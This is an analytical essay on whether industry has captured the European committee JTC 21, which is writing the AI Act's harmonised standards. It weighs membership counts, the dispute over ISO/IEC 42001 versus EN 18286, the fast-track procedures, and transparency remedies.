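In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler argued that industries succeed because each firm has a lot at stake in a rule, while the cost to any one member of the public is too small to organise over. Standards committees have the same imbalance. Unlike a job applicant, a firm that sells hiring software can justify paying someone to attend meetings for years.

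Later scholars thought the charge had become too easy to make. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reserve the term for regulation that an industry deliberately and consistently steers away from the public interest and towards its own. Under Carpenter's test, a critic must say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still helps but less than it should. Critics who say that JTC 21 is producing lightweight standards are mostly alleging weak capture.

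Kevin Wei and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which they interviewed 17 experts on US policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, making it the most commonly named channel.

The dispute over JTC 21 involves three claims that need separate evidence: that many committee members come from industry, that they change the text, and that their changes harm the public. Industry engineers could fill a committee and still write a strict standard, and a few people could be enough to capture a committee of 200.

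### Who has the majority

Corporate Europe Observatory's count, compiled mainly from LinkedIn, found that 78 of the 143 people counted, or 55%, worked for corporations or consultancies. In January 2025 the European Commission agreed that industry was in the majority. But thirteen months later it told the Ombudsman that, in a questionnaire launched by JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group on 14 March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no figure for any of these groups.

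Both counts are incomplete. The Commission had said there were more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the campaign group's list left out 57 of them. Industry and consultancies would have 39% of the seats if none of those 57 belonged to them, and 67.5% if all did. They would need 23 of the 57 for a majority, a smaller share than they had among the people the group found. A majority is therefore likely on this definition, but not certain.

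ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the questionnaire, and warns that they may not be representative. "More than half" of 146 could be as few as 74 people, or 38% of those eligible. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer. The Commission mentioned neither the response rate nor the warning when it presented the result to the Ombudsman. A summary of the results is on JTC 21's public website.

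The treatment of consultants may explain more of the conflict than the missing people do. A self-employed consultant who fills in a questionnaire may well choose "independent". If only the 54 corporate employees on Corporate Europe Observatory's list count as industry, the other 89 people, or 62%, are outside it. If the 24 consultants count as industry too, the non-industry side falls to 65 people, or 45%, made up of academics, civil society representatives and everyone the group left unclassified.

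Recounting the members will not settle which group consultants belong in, because that depends on their clients, whom they do not have to name. The numbers support the claim that industry is the largest single group on JTC 21, but they do not show that industry changed a standard. The best evidence for that is a dispute over one text.

### The push for ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 published its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the Act's standard for quality management, the procedures a provider uses to keep its products in line with the law. A company that already followed the international standard would then have had little left to do.

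The expert is anonymous, but it is on the record that a Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was also the editor for the item in JTC 21. An editor cannot impose a text on a committee, but having the committee start from a finished document that one side wrote is close to what Wei and colleagues' interviewees meant by agenda-setting.

The main objection concerned the meaning of risk. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. The Commission said ISO/IEC 42001 likewise dealt with risk to organisations, not risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring system wrongly rejects some disabled applicants and few of them ever find out, the risk to the provider is small because it can expect few complaints, but the risk to the applicants is large. The anonymous expert said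 the ISO definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

Another mismatch, according to Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, was that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on the European replacement, that the international standard also lets an organisation select from a list of controls. A harmonised standard is not allowed to leave a provider such an arbitrary choice.

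The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the ISO standard line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it where necessary. In October 2024 the standards bodies approved a separate European project, which became EN 18286.

### What the replacement contains

*prEN 18286*, the draft that CEN and CENELEC put out for public enquiry in October 2025, takes the opposite approach to risk. It defines risk as the Act does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm includes "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group. When judging the severity of a threat to rights, a provider has to consider how many people it affects, whether the damage is reversible, and whether those at risk are children or others who are especially exposed. The draft uses "quality"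 to mean compliance with the law, and a note distinguishes this from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, where the word also covers customers' expectations. The opening clause requires the provider to maintain its system "in order to protect health, safety and fundamental rights".

On other points the draft leaves the provider more freedom. It sets no numerical measure of severity. An annex on how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", which in standards means it is guidance, not a requirement. According to a note, checks on risk controls "can include" consultation with affected people, tests in real conditions and review by independent experts.

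The national standards bodies rejected this draft. Too few countries voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, and experts met in London for five days in March 2026 to deal with the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the standard passed. Under its revised scope, the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. Other passages may have changed too.

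The failed vote shows that the national bodies do not approve drafts automatically. It is unknown whether they wanted a stricter or a looser text, because work in progress is confidential and ETUC's newsletter does not break down the comments. A list of which countries asked for which changes would be better evidence about capture than any headcount.

CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 by 30 July 2026, when they promoted it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that follows the standard can now claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management system.

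CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry in November 2025, but as an ordinary European standard with no legal effect under the Act. EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, advises companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 to build on that work, so their investment keeps part of its value even though it no longer counts as compliance.

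### Two readings of the same episode

The Commission and the standards bodies think the system worked. Companies proposed a text that suited them, experts and officials found that it did not fit the law, and JTC 21 wrote another one. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials also reviewed the draft on cybersecurity, listed the changes needed before they could accept it, and prompted a comprehensive rewrite.

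Critics can reply that the attempt was real and came close enough to succeeding to delay the work by over a year, by Corporate Europe Observatory's estimate, and that SC 42 had not objected to the definition of risk. International standards could also still be used. SC 42 is leading work on one for logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, and JTC 21 expects it to support at least part of the Act's logging requirement.

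On Carpenter's test, the episode is good evidence of attempted influence but poor evidence of capture. The October 2025 draft moved closer to the Act's wording on the central point, and so closer to the public interest, if that wording is a fair proxy for it. But this was an easy case for the Commission, because the Act defines risk and officials could compare its definition with the standard's. They will have less to compare when a standard sets how much risk is acceptable. The separate standard on risk management, EN 18228, covers that question, and its December 2025 draft contains methods for deciding whether a provider has reached an acceptable level.

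The standard on bias is another harder test. Its draft scope covers bias that the provider or deployer (the organisation using the system) did not intend, "in line with their specifications" for the system. If an employer specifies a preference for candidates without career breaks, the system will exclude more mothers than fathers. A provider could argue that this pattern follows from the specification and falls outside the standard. Discrimination law would still apply, but the testing might not cover the pattern.

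The delay could have harmed the public even though the text improved. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at the international level. The EU later cited late standards when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The link between the dispute and that postponement is weak, however. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been the fastest option, so the companies that pushed for it were not obviously trying to delay the standards. Seventeen months passed between the Commission's request and the approval of the new project, but the international standard had not been published for the first seven of them, and the Act itself was not final until 2024. EN 18286 was also the first of the standards to be finished, so the dispute over it does not explain why the others are later.

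### The October 2025 shortcuts

Time pressure more clearly affected who could take part. On 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One was the small drafting group for six late standards. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these drafts "for information and final comments".

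The boards also allowed a draft that passes the public enquiry to skip the formal vote. Normally the committee works through the comments and revises the draft before that vote. If the vote is skipped, the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. Groups without a vote influence the standard at this stage mainly through comments, and comments held for the next version cannot affect the one that companies will follow first.

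EN 18286 shows what the rule could mean in practice. Had the draft passed in January 2026, the committee could have published it and left the 1,288 comments for later. Because the draft failed, the experts had to work through them, and the standard was approved less than five months after the enquiry closed. The revision added little delay compared with the years of delay before it.

CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the four recognised stakeholder organisations before deciding, that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. The Commission supported them at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, where its officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The officials also promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This should catch legal faults earlier, but officials will give their view before the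 public has commented.

The working group on risk management also narrowed its standard to finish it sooner. It set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. ETUC's newsletter does not identify who wrote them or who wanted to postpone them. A list of known risks would make it harder for a provider to overlook one, so the omission may matter to the people affected, whatever the reason for it.

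### Remedies and their objections

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new policies and laws. The Commission told the Ombudsman that these rules would not suit standardisation because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said a company that provides AI systems could not do this, so JTC 21 would lose expertise it needs.

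This objection is too broad. The Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups applies its conflict-of-interest test only to people appointed in a personal capacity. Companies can sit in the groups openly as representatives of an interest if they have signed the EU's lobbying register. A similar rule for JTC 21 could let Microsoft's engineers keep taking part but require them to disclose their employer, and it could require consultants to name their clients. That would address the complaint about hidden coordination more directly than changing the number of seats, and it would fit the European Ombudsman's November 2026 call for more transparency.

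The Commission also argues that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that decide their own procedures, and that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model. But the EU already imposes duties on these private bodies. The 2012 Standardisation Regulation requires them to publish a work programme, encourage small firms and societal groups to participate, and send the Commission any draft it requests. The proposed replacement for that regulation could add a duty to disclose employers and clients.

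A compulsory balance of seats is harder to defend because JTC 21 would have to turn away industry experts or find many more from outside industry, and the Commission already considers technical expertise scarce. The French standards body, AFNOR, is preparing EU-funded training for current and future members, which may help newcomers follow the work but does not pay for their time in meetings.

The most far-reaching remedy is for the Commission to write the rules itself as common specifications. Article 41 of the Act allows this on several grounds, including that the harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. If the standard on bias let providers avoid the problem by choosing how to define bias, the Commission could replace it. For now the Commission prefers to wait for JTC 21's standards, which it values for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus between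 industry and society.

Moving the drafting to the Commission would not end the lobbying. Stigler's Civil Aeronautics Board was a public agency, and companies that now send engineers to JTC 21 would send them to the Commission instead. But the Commission is subject to the EU's law on access to documents and answers to an elected Parliament, so outsiders would have a better chance of finding out who had asked for what.
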